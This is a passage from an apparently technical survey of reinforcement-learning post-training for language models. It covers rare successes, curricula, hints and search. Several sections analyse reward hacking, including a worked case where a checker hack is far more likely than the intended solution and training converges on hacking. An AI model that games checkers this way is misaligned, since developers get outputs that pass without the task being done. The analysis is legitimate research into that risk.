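On Qwen3-14B-Base, Lp-Reg averaged 60.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.5% for the best competing method and 57.4% for GRPO trained in the same on-policy way. Huang and colleagues report each method's best score during training, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with Lp-Reg for 3,000 steps, or 81,204 GPU-hours, without a collapse. Adding a plain entropy bonus lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score to 50.4% and the larger model's from 48.6% to 23.3%. Training collapsed when they removed the noise filter from Lp-Reg.

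These results show that preserving the right kind of variety can help on tasks that the model sometimes solves. They don't extend to an idea the model almost never produces, because the filter would treat a one-in-a-million token as noise. The penalty is also inactive when every rollout in a group fails, because none of them then has a negative advantage. Lp-Reg could still help indirectly if training on easier prompts would otherwise remove behaviors that a harder task needs.

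Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, consider prompts that already have a common solution and a rare one. An update can harm the rare solution if the group contains both passes and failures but no example of it. For a total success rate μ, a rare solution with probability τ and groups of N rollouts, this happens with probability

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

If μ is 50% and τ is 1%, the probability that a group has a signal but misses the rare solution is 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight and 72% for groups of 32. The risk is highest at intermediate sizes because very small groups often have no signal and very large ones usually include the rare solution. Plyusov and colleagues show that an update from a group that misses the rare solution can lower the total probability of the unsampled correct answers even as the overall success rate rises.

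The experiments with Qwen2.5-7B follow the same pattern. Average pass@256 in mathematics was 75.0% after training with groups of two responses, 64.1% with groups of eight and 70.1% with groups of 32. F-GRPO multiplies each group's advantages by (1 − the group's success rate)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5, so prompts that the model already solves have less influence on training. With groups of eight, it raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3% and pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6%.

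The base model's pass@256 was 70.5%, so F-GRPO mostly prevented a loss of coverage and did not add any. Lowering the learning rate to match F-GRPO's smaller average update brought pass@256 to 69.2%, which suggests that much of the gain in pass@256 came from changing the policy less. When every rollout in a group fails, the advantages are all zero, and F-GRPO multiplies them by one, so they stay at zero. Like Lp-Reg, F-GRPO can preserve a success that the policy still samples, but it does not help the policy find the first one.

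### A hack at 10^−5 and a solution at 10^−9

Suppose that on every prompt, the base model hacks the checker in one rollout in 100,000 and solves the task as intended in one in a billion. Over 768,000 training rollouts, the expected number of hacks is about eight, and the chance of at least one intended solution is 0.08%.

The nearest-policy rule predicts that the trained model will hack in 99.99% of its rollouts. Exact gradient ascent on a table of logits favours the hack even more, with hacks outnumbering intended solutions by about three million to one by the time half of all rollouts pass. If the first success determines what a run learns, 9,999 of every 10,000 successful runs will learn to hack and one will learn to solve the task.

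Even that one run is doubtful. Hacks occur about once every 130 steps, so a single update would have to make the intended solution roughly 10,000 times more likely for it to reappear before the next hack. With a smaller increase, the hack would remain the more common success and would probably take over.

All three accounts agree in practice, because chance and the choice of optimizer can make little difference when the ratio is 10,000 to 1. Only drift could easily change the prediction, by making one kind of success more likely before either has earned a reward. Coverage theory is no more reassuring, because it measures how many rollouts are needed to earn reward by any means. That takes about 100,000 rollouts here, while the intended solution alone would take a billion.

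If the designers fix the checker before training, the hack no longer earns anything and the total success rate falls to 10^−9. The run will then most likely never find a success, and so never learn the intended solution. If they don't fix the checker, the policy will eventually hack in nearly every rollout, and GRPO's signal will disappear again. If an intended solution then appeared in a group with 15 hacks, it would get the same reward as they do, so its advantage would be zero.

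## How intermediate rewards and curricula change the outcome

When full success is too rare to find by sampling, developers can reward something easier first. An *intermediate reward* gives credit for partial progress, and a *curriculum* trains the model on tasks in a planned order, usually from easier to harder. Both can make the first success come much sooner. They can also change which kind of success the model ends up with, although in one simple case they don't.

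### When the route makes no difference

Let W be the set of rollouts that earn the easier reward. If every full success also earns it, S lies inside W. With exact updates, the first stage turns the base model p into p(·|W). The second stage conditions that policy on S, which gives each rollout y in S the probability

( p(y) / p(W) ) ÷ ( p(S) / p(W) ) = p(y) / p(S)

The p(W) terms cancel and leave p(·|S), the same policy as conditioning on S directly. This works for any number of stages if each success set contains the next, such as passing the first test, then the first two, then all of them. The stages change only the number of rollouts needed. Four nested stages that each keep one rollout in 1,000 need about 4,000 in total, instead of about a trillion.

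Graded rewards can also leave the relative probabilities of full successes unchanged. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy is proportional to p · exp(r/β), so two full successes that earn the same warm-up reward r keep the probability ratio they had under p. The fraction of tests passed meets this condition because every program in S passes all the tests.

### A warm-up that favours one route

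Other warm-up rewards treat full successes unequally. Take two strategies for proving a theorem, A and B, with base probabilities of 10^−9 and 10^−12. During the warm-up, a grader gives credit for intermediate results that appear in a reference proof. Strategy B happens to use more of them, so it earns 0.5 while A earns 0.1. With β = 0.05 and almost every other rollout earning nothing, the probabilities change as follows:

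| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Ratio A : B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10^−9 | 10^−12 | 1,000 : 1 |
| Warm-up multiplier, exp(r/β) | 7.4 | 22,026 | |
| After the warm-up | 7.4 × 10^−9 | 2.2 × 10^−8 | about 1 : 3 |
| After pass-or-fail training that preserves ratios | 25% | 75% | about 1 : 3 |

The final policy is KL-minimal relative to the warmed-up model but not the base model. It lies 25.3 nats from the base model, while p(·|S) is only 20.7 nats away. Someone who knew only the base model's probabilities and the final reward would have predicted a policy that uses strategy A 99.9% of the time.

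A small difference in the warm-up reward is enough to do this. Canceling a ratio of R takes a gap of β · ln R between the two rewards, which is 0.35 for a ratio of 1,000 at β = 0.05. The warm-up in the example is also too weak to help much, because the chance of full success afterwards is still only one in 34 million. At β = 0.02, the warm-up would raise B to about 7% of all rollouts, but B would then be 485,000 times more common than A. A warm-up strong enough to make success common can easily override the base model's preferences.

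The KL penalty in the last stage could undo the change. If developers still measure the penalty from the original base model, the optimum of the last stage has the original ratio of 1,000 to 1, whatever happened in earlier stages. Training would restore that ratio only if it ran long enough to reach the optimum and kept sampling strategy A along the way. If developers measure the penalty from the warmed-up model, or drop it, nothing pushes the ratio back toward 1,000 to 1.

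### Lost alternatives and shared weights

Even a neutral warm-up can change the result if its updates are not exact. Suppose 99% of the successful attempts at an easy version of a task use method X and 1% use method Y. Method X solves the full version once in a million attempts and Y once in a thousand, so Y accounts for 91% of the successes on the full version. The easy version rewards both methods equally, but plain gradient ascent increases the share of the more common one. If Y's share has fallen to one in a million by the end of the easy stage, X will account for 99.9% of the successes on the full version. The overall success rate will also be about 11 times lower than if Y had kept its 1%, so in this case a shorter warm-up would have been better.

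The argument about nested sets also assumes that every stage uses the same prompt, while curricula generally use different ones. If the policy were a table with separate probabilities for each prompt, training on easy prompts would have no effect on the hard ones. Any gain on a hard task from practice on an easier one must therefore come from the weights that the two tasks share. The base model's probabilities on the hard task don't determine the size of this gain or which strategy it favours.

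### From no passes to nearly all

DELTA, the benchmark that *RL Grokking Recipe* introduces, shows how much a warm-up can matter. One of its tasks is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. DELTA uses a new text language for the factories and new puzzles, so that models could not have seen the solutions in pretraining. Its programs have two main kinds of node. Pullers remove a colour from the front of the tape and route the robot by that colour, and painters add a colour to the end. The prompt explains the syntax.

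The main experiment uses the HAS family of puzzles, in which the factory must accept exactly those tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. There are 742 training problems and 100 test problems. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had a pass@128 of zero, which gives an upper bound on its success rate but no lower bound. Training used GRPO with 48 prompts per step, 16 rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty.

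| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail only | No progress |
| Fraction of tests passed | Levels off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test |
| Fraction of tests passed, then pass or fail | Full passes stay below 1% for about 450 steps, then rise quickly to nearly 100% |

Partial credit probably stalled because a program can earn it without being close to a solution. For example, a factory that rejects every tape passes every test that expects a rejection. The warm-up was still useful, because pass-or-fail training worked only after it. The listed settings include only one random seed, so luck in finding the first few successes may explain part of the difference. However, the same long plateau and sudden rise also occurred with a different model, Nemotron-14B.

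They call this sudden rise *grokking* and describe it as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy, but the curve alone does not establish that. Gradient ascent on a table of logits also spends most of its time at low success rates, so a long plateau followed by a quick rise can occur without any discovery at the turning point.

The published examples suggest that the base model already had part of the right approach. When asked to detect the sequence BRRR, it planned a state machine that tracks how much of the sequence it has matched. But its program rejected the tape at the first mismatch instead of going back to an earlier state, and it left out the keyword that declares each node's type. The trained model also used a state machine but made neither mistake.

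Two further techniques made the rise come earlier. *Experience replay* stores successful rollouts and adds up to three of them when the same prompt comes up again. With replay, progress after the rise was slower than in the ordinary run. Adding feedback, in which the model sees the failed tests and continues its answer, brought the rise forward further but made training less stable. The model often kept its wrong solution even after seeing the failures.

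A curriculum could replace the partial credit, but only with the right intermediate task. The model was trained on three basic families of puzzles, then on either REGEX or COMPR, and finally on HAS. After REGEX, which also involves matching patterns in the tape, it solved nearly all of HAS. After COMPR, which treats the colours as binary digits and compares numbers, its pass rate stayed low. The two families are about equally hard for current models, so difficulty does not explain the difference. Warming up with partial credit does not always work either. On PREPEND, a harder family that requires adding colours to the front of the tape, partial credit rose a little and levelled off, and no program passed all the tests.

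These experiments show that the training path can determine whether a model learns a task. They are much weaker evidence that the path determines which solution the model learns, because they report pass rates and do not sort the passing programs by method.

### Combining skills

DELTA's other main task, BouncingSim, tests whether a model can combine skills that it learned separately. The model has to write a program that predicts where a ball will be after bouncing inside a polygon. Training covered six skills, such as rotating containers and gravity, with 1,000 problems for each. The reward was pass-or-fail, with no warm-up, because the base model could already solve some of the problems.

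After training, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of the skills, compared with almost none before. It also solved 50–75% of slightly harder versions of the single-skill problems, but only single-digit percentages of much harder ones. Its success rate stayed near zero on *transformative* problems, which involve special starting conditions that make the ball's path perfectly periodic. The run had no warm-up, so this failure is little evidence about warm-ups, but it suggests a limit to how far RL on ordinary cases carries over to a different kind of problem.

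The same group had found much less transfer in mathematics. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after RL, models often scored above 69% on individual skills but usually failed on problems that required combining two of them. The DELTA team suggests that code is easier to combine because a program can merge two modules. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that training on separate skills may not be enough for a model to combine them, whereas training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

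Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* using 25 string functions with meaningless names, such as func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does. Then they hid the definitions and trained the model to predict the output of single functions or of pairs, where one function is applied to the result of another. The test problems used functions left out of this second stage. For comparison, they tried *rejection fine-tuning*, which trains the model to imitate only its own correct rollouts.

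| Second-stage training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL that included problems with two chained functions raised accuracy on chains of four from 1% to 15%, although no training problem had more than two functions. In most wrong answers before this training, the model ignored part of the chain. Afterwards, it failed mainly because it misapplied a single function. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Accuracy with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35% in a model that had learned the basics of Countdown, while a model without those basics failed completely.

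Later papers found that practising combinations helps, but they differ on whether RL can teach a model to combine skills if it cannot already do so. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used a version of the same string task and also found that RL after supervised training improved accuracy on chains of different lengths. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of mathematics problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%, though success was not rare before this training. But Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found that RL did not improve accuracy on chains of three to five arithmetic problems unless the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. They conclude that RL extends the ability to combine skills but does not create it.

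The two results may be compatible. Yuan and colleagues started RL on pairs, which their model could often solve given enough attempts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight to longer chains, where a model with no practice at combining anything may have had almost no successes to reinforce. The results in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fit this explanation. On chains of four string functions, direct RL stayed below 3%. A supervised warm-up on combined problems reached 40–48%, depending on the set of functions, and RL then raised this to 50–61% with half the training tokens.

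### Lengthening the task in stages

The same approach can work for long tasks. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked grade-school mathematics problems so that each required the previous answer, and rewarded only the final answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. The other rows show the starting model and three alternatives with equal compute.

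| Training | Accuracy on chains of 2 | Chains of 5 | Chains of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.1% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Single problems only | 37.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Chains of 5 only | 43.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Even mixture of lengths 1 to 5 | 12.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Curriculum from 1 to 5 | 58.5% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

Accuracy on single problems does not explain these results. The starting model solved 83% of them. If its errors were independent, it would have solved about 69% of the chains of two, but it solved only 35%. Motwani and colleagues infer that long chains need extra skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results. On chains longer than any in training, the curriculum model also stayed ahead of the starting model with 128 attempts.

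They also give a theoretical reason for using a curriculum. The signal in a batch of rollouts is proportional to the batch size times the success rate, so direct training on a long task needs very large batches. Under a curriculum, the policy has nearly mastered the earlier steps, so the signal depends mainly on its success rate at the next step. In their model, the required batch size grows exponentially with task length under direct training but linearly under a curriculum.

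The proof assumes that each step has its own parameters, that the model masters each stage before moving on and that it forgets nothing. The experiment was far from these conditions, with accuracy on chains of two still below 60% at the end. The poor result for the even mixture is also puzzling. A fifth of the mixture was single problems, so the model should have had plenty of successes to learn from, and lack of signal can't explain why it ended up worse than it started.

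The proof requires the success rate at every step to stay above some fixed minimum. A curriculum therefore helps when a solution is long, but not when it needs an idea the model almost never produces, unless practice on other tasks makes that idea more likely. Difficulty also depends on more than length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models learning Countdown mastered balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones.

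### Was the probability already there?

These results are all compatible with the claim that a warm-up only reveals probability that the base model already had. In one sense this is always true, since p(S) is practically never zero. The claim would be more interesting if the base model would have succeeded without the warm-up, given a few times more attempts.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) studies RL on a small model whose pretraining data was fully controlled. The data contained sequences of rewriting steps, each applying one rule to a string of letters. In the RL task, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time takes too many tokens, so the model has to combine several rules into one step, which it had never seen in pretraining. On the two hardest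 levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL on only the three easier levels, the model could solve problems on the two hardest levels within 16 attempts.

Judging by the training logs, the easier problems seem to have acted as a curriculum. At first, the model became better at applying single rules. Steps that combined rules became more common from around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500. By the end, most combined steps reused combinations the model had found earlier in training.

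About 33,000 failures on the hardest levels are consistent with an average success rate of up to 0.01%, so the experiment can't prove that success was negligible at the start. But "revealing" is a poor description of what happened, because the model got better at single steps, then at combining them, and each improvement made the next one easier to find. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly argues that success after training may depend on which component skills a model has and what prevents it from combining them, not only on whether it ever samples a complete solution.

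If a warm-up raises the chance of success from 10^−12 to 10^−3, whether it revealed the ability or created it depends partly on how we define those words. But it is a factual question whether the warm-up changed the proportions of different kinds of success. A warm-up that only revealed existing probability would leave those proportions as they were in p(·|S), while one that favoured a particular strategy would change them.

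### Testing whether the path changes the strategy

The rewriting experiment also gives some evidence on this point. The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so a solution with an invalid shortcut could earn as much as a correct one. Rejection fine-tuning produced many more invalid steps than GRPO did, even though both started from the same pretrained model and used the same prompts and reward. The form of the updates therefore affected how the model tried to solve the problems, although the two methods also reached different success rates.

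Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by what each method does with failures. In a group of G rollouts with n successes, let k⁺ be the number of successes that contain some feature and k⁻ the number of failures that contain it. The total advantage that GRPO gives to rollouts with the feature is proportional to

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

If an invalid step appears in 1 of 4 successes and 6 of 12 failures, GRPO makes it less common, because its frequency is lower among successes (0.25) than among failures (0.5). Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, so it imitates the one that contains the invalid step. GRPO also reinforces an invalid step if it is more common among successes, as an effective reward hack would be.

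Krishnamurthy and colleagues come closer to testing path dependence directly. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic problems that can be solved either forward from the start or backward from the end. One copy learned the forward method, one the backward method, and one an even mixture of the two. All three scored about 80% on short problems. After the same RL on longer problems, the mixed model scored above 95% and the other two only about 50–60%. Each single-method model got better at its own method but did not find the other, while the mixed model learned to choose the better method for each type of problem.

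So models with similar scores can use different strategies after identical RL. But the three models had different probabilities when RL began, and the nearest-policy rule predicts different results from different starting policies. The experiment is an example of path dependence if the fine-tuning counts as part of the path, but this report treats the fine-tuned model as the base model, so the results fit the rule at least roughly.

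The mixed model ended up using the backward method more often than the rule predicts. On long problems where the unknown is the starting value, the backward-only model succeeded 39% of the time before RL and the forward-only model 11%. If the mixed model had the same success rates for each method, p(·|S) would assign the backward method a probability of about 78%. After training, the mixed model almost always used it. Either gradient ascent's tendency to amplify the more common success or the backward method's improvement during training could explain the difference.

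In a more direct test, every run would start from the same base model and end with the same prompts and pass-or-fail reward. The runs would differ only in their warm-up, which would favour either the forward or the backward method. Both methods should be able to solve the final task, so that a difference in strategy doesn't just reflect a difference in success. Researchers would then compare runs with equal success rates and sort the passing rollouts by method.

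Each warm-up would need many random seeds, because the first success in any run depends partly on chance. If the backward method dominated 9 of 10 runs after one warm-up and 3 of 10 after the other, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Longer training with the final reward would show whether the difference persists. Ideally, the base model would also succeed at the task often enough to measure how often its successes use each method. If runs matched those proportions after both warm-ups, that would support the sceptic, while a lasting difference between the two groups would show path dependence in the strategy itself.

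## Reaching success through demonstrations, hints and search

With a curriculum, the model still has to find every success on its own. Developers can also supply successes from elsewhere by showing the model worked solutions, giving it the start of a solution to finish, or running a search that looks further ahead than the model does. These successes come from a different distribution than the base model's, and training moves the policy towards them.

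### Successes from another source

If training perfectly imitates the successes of an outside source μ, the policy ends at μ(·|S) rather than p(·|S). For example, the earlier base model hacks with probability 10^−9 and solves the task honestly with probability 10^−12, so the nearest policy that always succeeds would hack 99.9% of the time. If human demonstrators hack in only 1% of their passing attempts and solve the task honestly in the rest, a perfect imitator would also hack 1% of the time. The imitator would be 27.5 nats from the base model, about 6.8 nats farther than the nearest successful policy, assuming that hacks and honest solutions are each distributed the same way in the demonstrations as in the base model.

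Even slight imitation can be enough. Suppose the model imitates a demonstrator who always passes in one rollout in a million, and otherwise behaves as before. Its own successes had a total probability of 10^−9, so they now account for only 0.1% of the passes. When success is rare, almost any outside source swamps the base model's preferences. (Real fine-tuning doesn't mix whole responses in this way. It also changes the probability of behaviour that no demonstration contained.)

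The nearest-policy rule may still hold for the RL that follows, but the starting point is then the model trained on the demonstrations. If the outside source supplies rollouts during RL, it may not be possible to predict the result even from that starting point.

### Demonstrations and further pretraining

Demonstrations can help even when none of them succeeds. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of RL, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before RL, Qwen often checked its work and abandoned failing approaches, while Llama rarely did.

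To test whether these habits explained the gap, they fine-tuned Llama on examples written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples showed backtracking, either alone or combined with verification, subgoal setting (splitting the problem into steps) or backward chaining (working back from the target). RL then brought Llama to about Qwen's level. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked just as well. Examples that replaced the reasoning with placeholder text of the same length left Llama at about 30–35%, so longer answers alone don't explain the gain.

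The wrong answers gave Llama no successes to copy, so they probably made success more likely by teaching it to notice a failed attempt and try again. In the earlier step-by-step formula, this corresponds to raising the probability of actions that improve the chance of passing later.

The choice of examples also affected which habits survived RL, even with the same original model, game and reward. When the examples showed all four habits, RL strengthened backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. Subgoal setting and backward chaining each persisted through RL when the examples paired them with backtracking alone.

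The experiments above did not control what the models had seen in pretraining. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems. They could put the same arithmetic into different settings, such as a zoo or a school, and vary the number of operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was also right.

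In one experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 20 operations in one setting, but only two-operation problems in another. RL then trained the model on both settings equally, at every level of difficulty. RL failed to transfer the skill to the second setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but at 1% the model learned to solve problems there with as many as 20 operations.

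The threshold for these models therefore lies between 0.1% and 1% of the training data. This is not a success rate, and 1% of 10 billion tokens is still about 100 million tokens. The result does support the view that RL can combine skills that pretraining covered only thinly. Zhang and colleagues compared correct solutions in the second setting with the patterns of reasoning in the first. On easier problems, the models mostly reused those patterns, but on harder ones they produced more new structures.

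Another experiment varied the difficulty of the RL problems. The base model was trained on problems with up to 10 operations and sometimes solved those with 11 to 14 when given 128 attempts. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations also improved pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20, where the base model had scored near zero. RL on problems with 17 to 20 operations produced little or no gain.

Developers can move this boundary by *mid-training*, which continues pretraining on data closer to the RL tasks. With the same total compute, mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations and then running RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. A lot of mid-training followed by a little RL gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems in the middle range, while the hardest problems needed more RL. Mid-training can also teach unwanted behaviour, for example if the added documents describe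 reward hacks.

### Finishing someone else's solution

A hint can make success likely without changing the model at all. Suppose a proof begins with an idea z that the base model produces with probability 10^−20. Once z is in place, the model completes the proof 5% of the time. The probability of succeeding this way is

p(z) · V(z) = 10^−20 · 0.05 = 5 × 10^−22

If the prompt supplies z, the first factor disappears and one attempt in 20 succeeds. RL can then raise the completion rate to 90%, but that alone makes success without the hint only 18 times more likely. If the model were a table of probabilities, training on completions would never make z more common. Any larger gain depends on how the network generalizes from the hinted prompt to the original one. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) introduces *PrefixRL*, a method that relies on this transfer. The paper calls the transfer *back-generalization*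 and says it is not fully understood.

*POPE* tests such transfer on hard mathematics problems. For each problem, the researchers look for the shortest opening of a human-written solution that lets the base model succeed at least once. They then train the model on equal numbers of prompts with and without these hints. The model never learns to imitate the human text directly. The table shows success on the training problems when no hints are given.

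| Training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | One attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| RL without hints | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| RL with hinted and unhinted prompts | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Imitation of the opening plus the model's own successful completion | 5.1% | 24.5% |
| Imitation of full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |

The hints helped, but plain RL produced most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. The base model had failed all 128 attempts on each of these problems during selection, but it later succeeded in 0.57% of attempts. Success was therefore rare on average but not negligible, since a problem with that success rate fails 128 times in a row about 48% of the time.

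The hints made a much larger difference when the researchers added about 1,000 easier problems. Success on the hard problems then fell to 2.2% without hints, compared with 14.0% with hints. POPE attributes this to *ray interference*, in which training concentrates on problems that already earn reward and slows progress on the others. This seems to conflict with the graph-search experiments by Prakash and Buvanesh, where easier examples made the hard task learnable. The difference may depend on how closely the easy problems are related to the hard ones. In a small test with one easy and one hard problem, a closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one, while an unrelated one slowed it down.

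The researchers think the transfer comes from overlap between hinted and unhinted reasoning. When a model revisits and rephrases the hint, it practises steps it might also reach without the hint. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to any part of the hint. The model then solved more of the hinted problems, but its pass@32 on the unhinted ones fell.

Solutions to one problem suggest that the hint also influences the model's method. After ordinary POPE training, the model's solution without the hint used several ideas from the human text, but when training included an instruction not to repeat the hint, the model used a different approach. One example is weak evidence, though it is directly relevant to which solutions training produces.

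*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) suggests that hints can help a model on the prompts that contain them yet add little to what RL achieves without them. Its hints describe how to set up a problem without giving the answer. On 160 hard training problems, adding such a hint raised the share that the model at least partly solved within eight samples from 6.2% to 17.5%. But a model trained with hints scored only 0.009 and 0.019 higher than two runs without them, and the experiment could not distinguish these differences from noise. RL without hints had already raised pass@8 on the 160 problems from 5.6% to 34.4%.

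### How much a success owes to the hint

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this dependence. They take the successful rollouts that the model produces with a hint and compare their log-probabilities with and without it. The average difference, which they call *hint reliance*, equals

ln(p_h / p) + D( P_h(·|S) ‖ P(·|S) )

where p_h and p are the success rates with and without the hint, and P_h and P are the corresponding distributions over rollouts. This is the identity behind the nearest-policy rule, applied to hinted successes. The first term measures how much more often the model succeeds with the hint. The second measures how far the hint changes the mix of successes, so a hint that makes one rare method dominate scores high on it.

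As with the earlier lower bound on p(S), it follows that the unhinted success rate is at least p_h · exp(−hint reliance).

Xia and colleagues train a second model to write hints, rewarding hints that produce a mixture of passes and failures and have low reliance. On six mathematics benchmarks, their method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score to 44.2%, compared with 42.7% without the low-reliance reward and 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. They report the best checkpoint from each run, so the scores are somewhat optimistic. The low-reliance hints were shorter and more general. For one geometry problem, the low-reliance hint was to introduce a parameter and then eliminate it, while the hint produced without that reward wrote out the coordinates.

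Dividing reliance by the number of tokens, as is done in practice, weakens its link to the bound. A 2,000-token solution with a reliance of 0.01 nats per token has a total reliance of 20 nats. If the hinted success rate is 50%, the bound guarantees an unhinted success rate of only one in a billion, but the hint is rewarded as if it were almost fully transferable.

Another approach is to correct for the hint in the update. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, point out that most hint methods improve the policy's performance on the hinted prompt, while users will give it the original one. They multiply each output's update by the ratio of its probability without the hint to its probability with the hint, so successes that depended heavily on the hint count for less.

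In its ideal form, however, this correction brings back the original problem, because the expected update becomes exactly the unhinted policy gradient, which is proportional to the unhinted success rate. If that rate is 10^−9, the expected update towards success is tiny, even though the hinted rollouts often pass. The average update from failures shrinks with the success rate too, because gradients of the log-probability average to zero over all of a policy's outputs. This weakens Agrawal and colleagues' argument that failures can still provide an update when the unhinted success rate is near zero.

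Their practical algorithm applies the ratio to each token separately and limits its size, so it does not follow the ideal gradient exactly. They tested it on 595 problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed 64 times each:

| Training | Hard training problems, 7B model | Average on three benchmarks, 7B | Hard training problems, 3B model | Average on three benchmarks, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 1.0% | 27.8% | 1.0% | 23.5% |
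| Hints without correction (their version of POPE) | 6.8% | 30.3% | 6.1% | 24.0% |
| Hints with correction | 6.2% | 31.7% | 1.3% | 25.2% |

With the smaller model, the correction removed nearly all of the hints' benefit on the hard problems. This would be expected if the correction gives less weight to successes that the model could hardly reach without hints. The benchmark scores still improved. The results for the smaller model come from a single training run, so the differences could partly be noise.

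A related method, *self-distillation*, trains the model to reproduce, without the hint, the probabilities it assigns when it sees the hint. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the gains from two such methods do not consistently carry over to unseen problems and come largely from overfitting or from transferring reasoning behaviour the model already had.

### Search and self-play

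Search can find strong behaviour that no human has demonstrated. The best-known example is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. AlphaGo's policy had learned from human games, and DeepMind put the chance of a human playing move 37 of the second game at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played it because its search, which explored possible continuations and estimated who would win, rated the move highly.

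A move with that probability is easy to sample, since 10,000 tries in the same position would produce it about once. Recognizing that it is good is harder, because the result of the game depends on many later moves. Search addresses this by comparing moves from the same position and spending more simulations on those that look promising. The shares of simulations that the moves receive then form a better policy than the one that guided the search.

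Training towards this improved policy is also much faster for rare moves, because the update isn't multiplied by the move's current probability, as it is in the ordinary policy gradient. Suppose a policy gives a move a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the move wins 55% of the time, compared with 50% for the usual moves. The policy gradient raises the move's logit at a rate of 0.0001 × 0.05, or five in a million. If the search uses 70% of its simulations on the move, imitating the search raises the logit at a rate of about 0.7, which is 140,000 times faster.

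Search can still miss a good move if its probability is very low, because AlphaGo and its successors use the policy to decide which moves to explore. To counter this, AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, added random noise to the probabilities at the current position during training. This is feasible in Go because a position has at most 362 legal moves, but random noise would hardly ever produce a missing idea that takes a whole paragraph of text.

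AlphaGo Zero began with random play and no human games. A random player has practically no chance against a professional, but AlphaGo Zero played against itself, and two equally bad players each win about half of their games. Self-play therefore keeps the success rate near 50% from the beginning. What counts as success changes during training, because the opponent improves too. The sets of games that count as successes at different stages are not nested, so the earlier argument that a sequence of stages leaves the final policy unchanged does not apply.

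Success in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances, depends much more on what the others expect than it does in Go, where a good enough player can do well against anyone. In 2021, researchers at Facebook trained an agent from scratch for a version without communication and found that its strategy was incompatible with those of agents initially trained on human games. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) instead penalizes the KL divergence from a fixed human-like policy, with penalties of different strengths.

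In a simpler game, two drivers earn full reward if they always choose the same side of the road, whether left or right. Self-play that starts with both sides equally likely will settle on one by chance. If humans drive on the left 90% of the time, a KL penalty for diverging from human behaviour favours the left. The reward for coordination doesn't determine which side the drivers choose, so that depends on the starting policy, chance or an explicit penalty.

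### Learning on the problem itself

AlphaProof combines these ideas in mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) later described the method.

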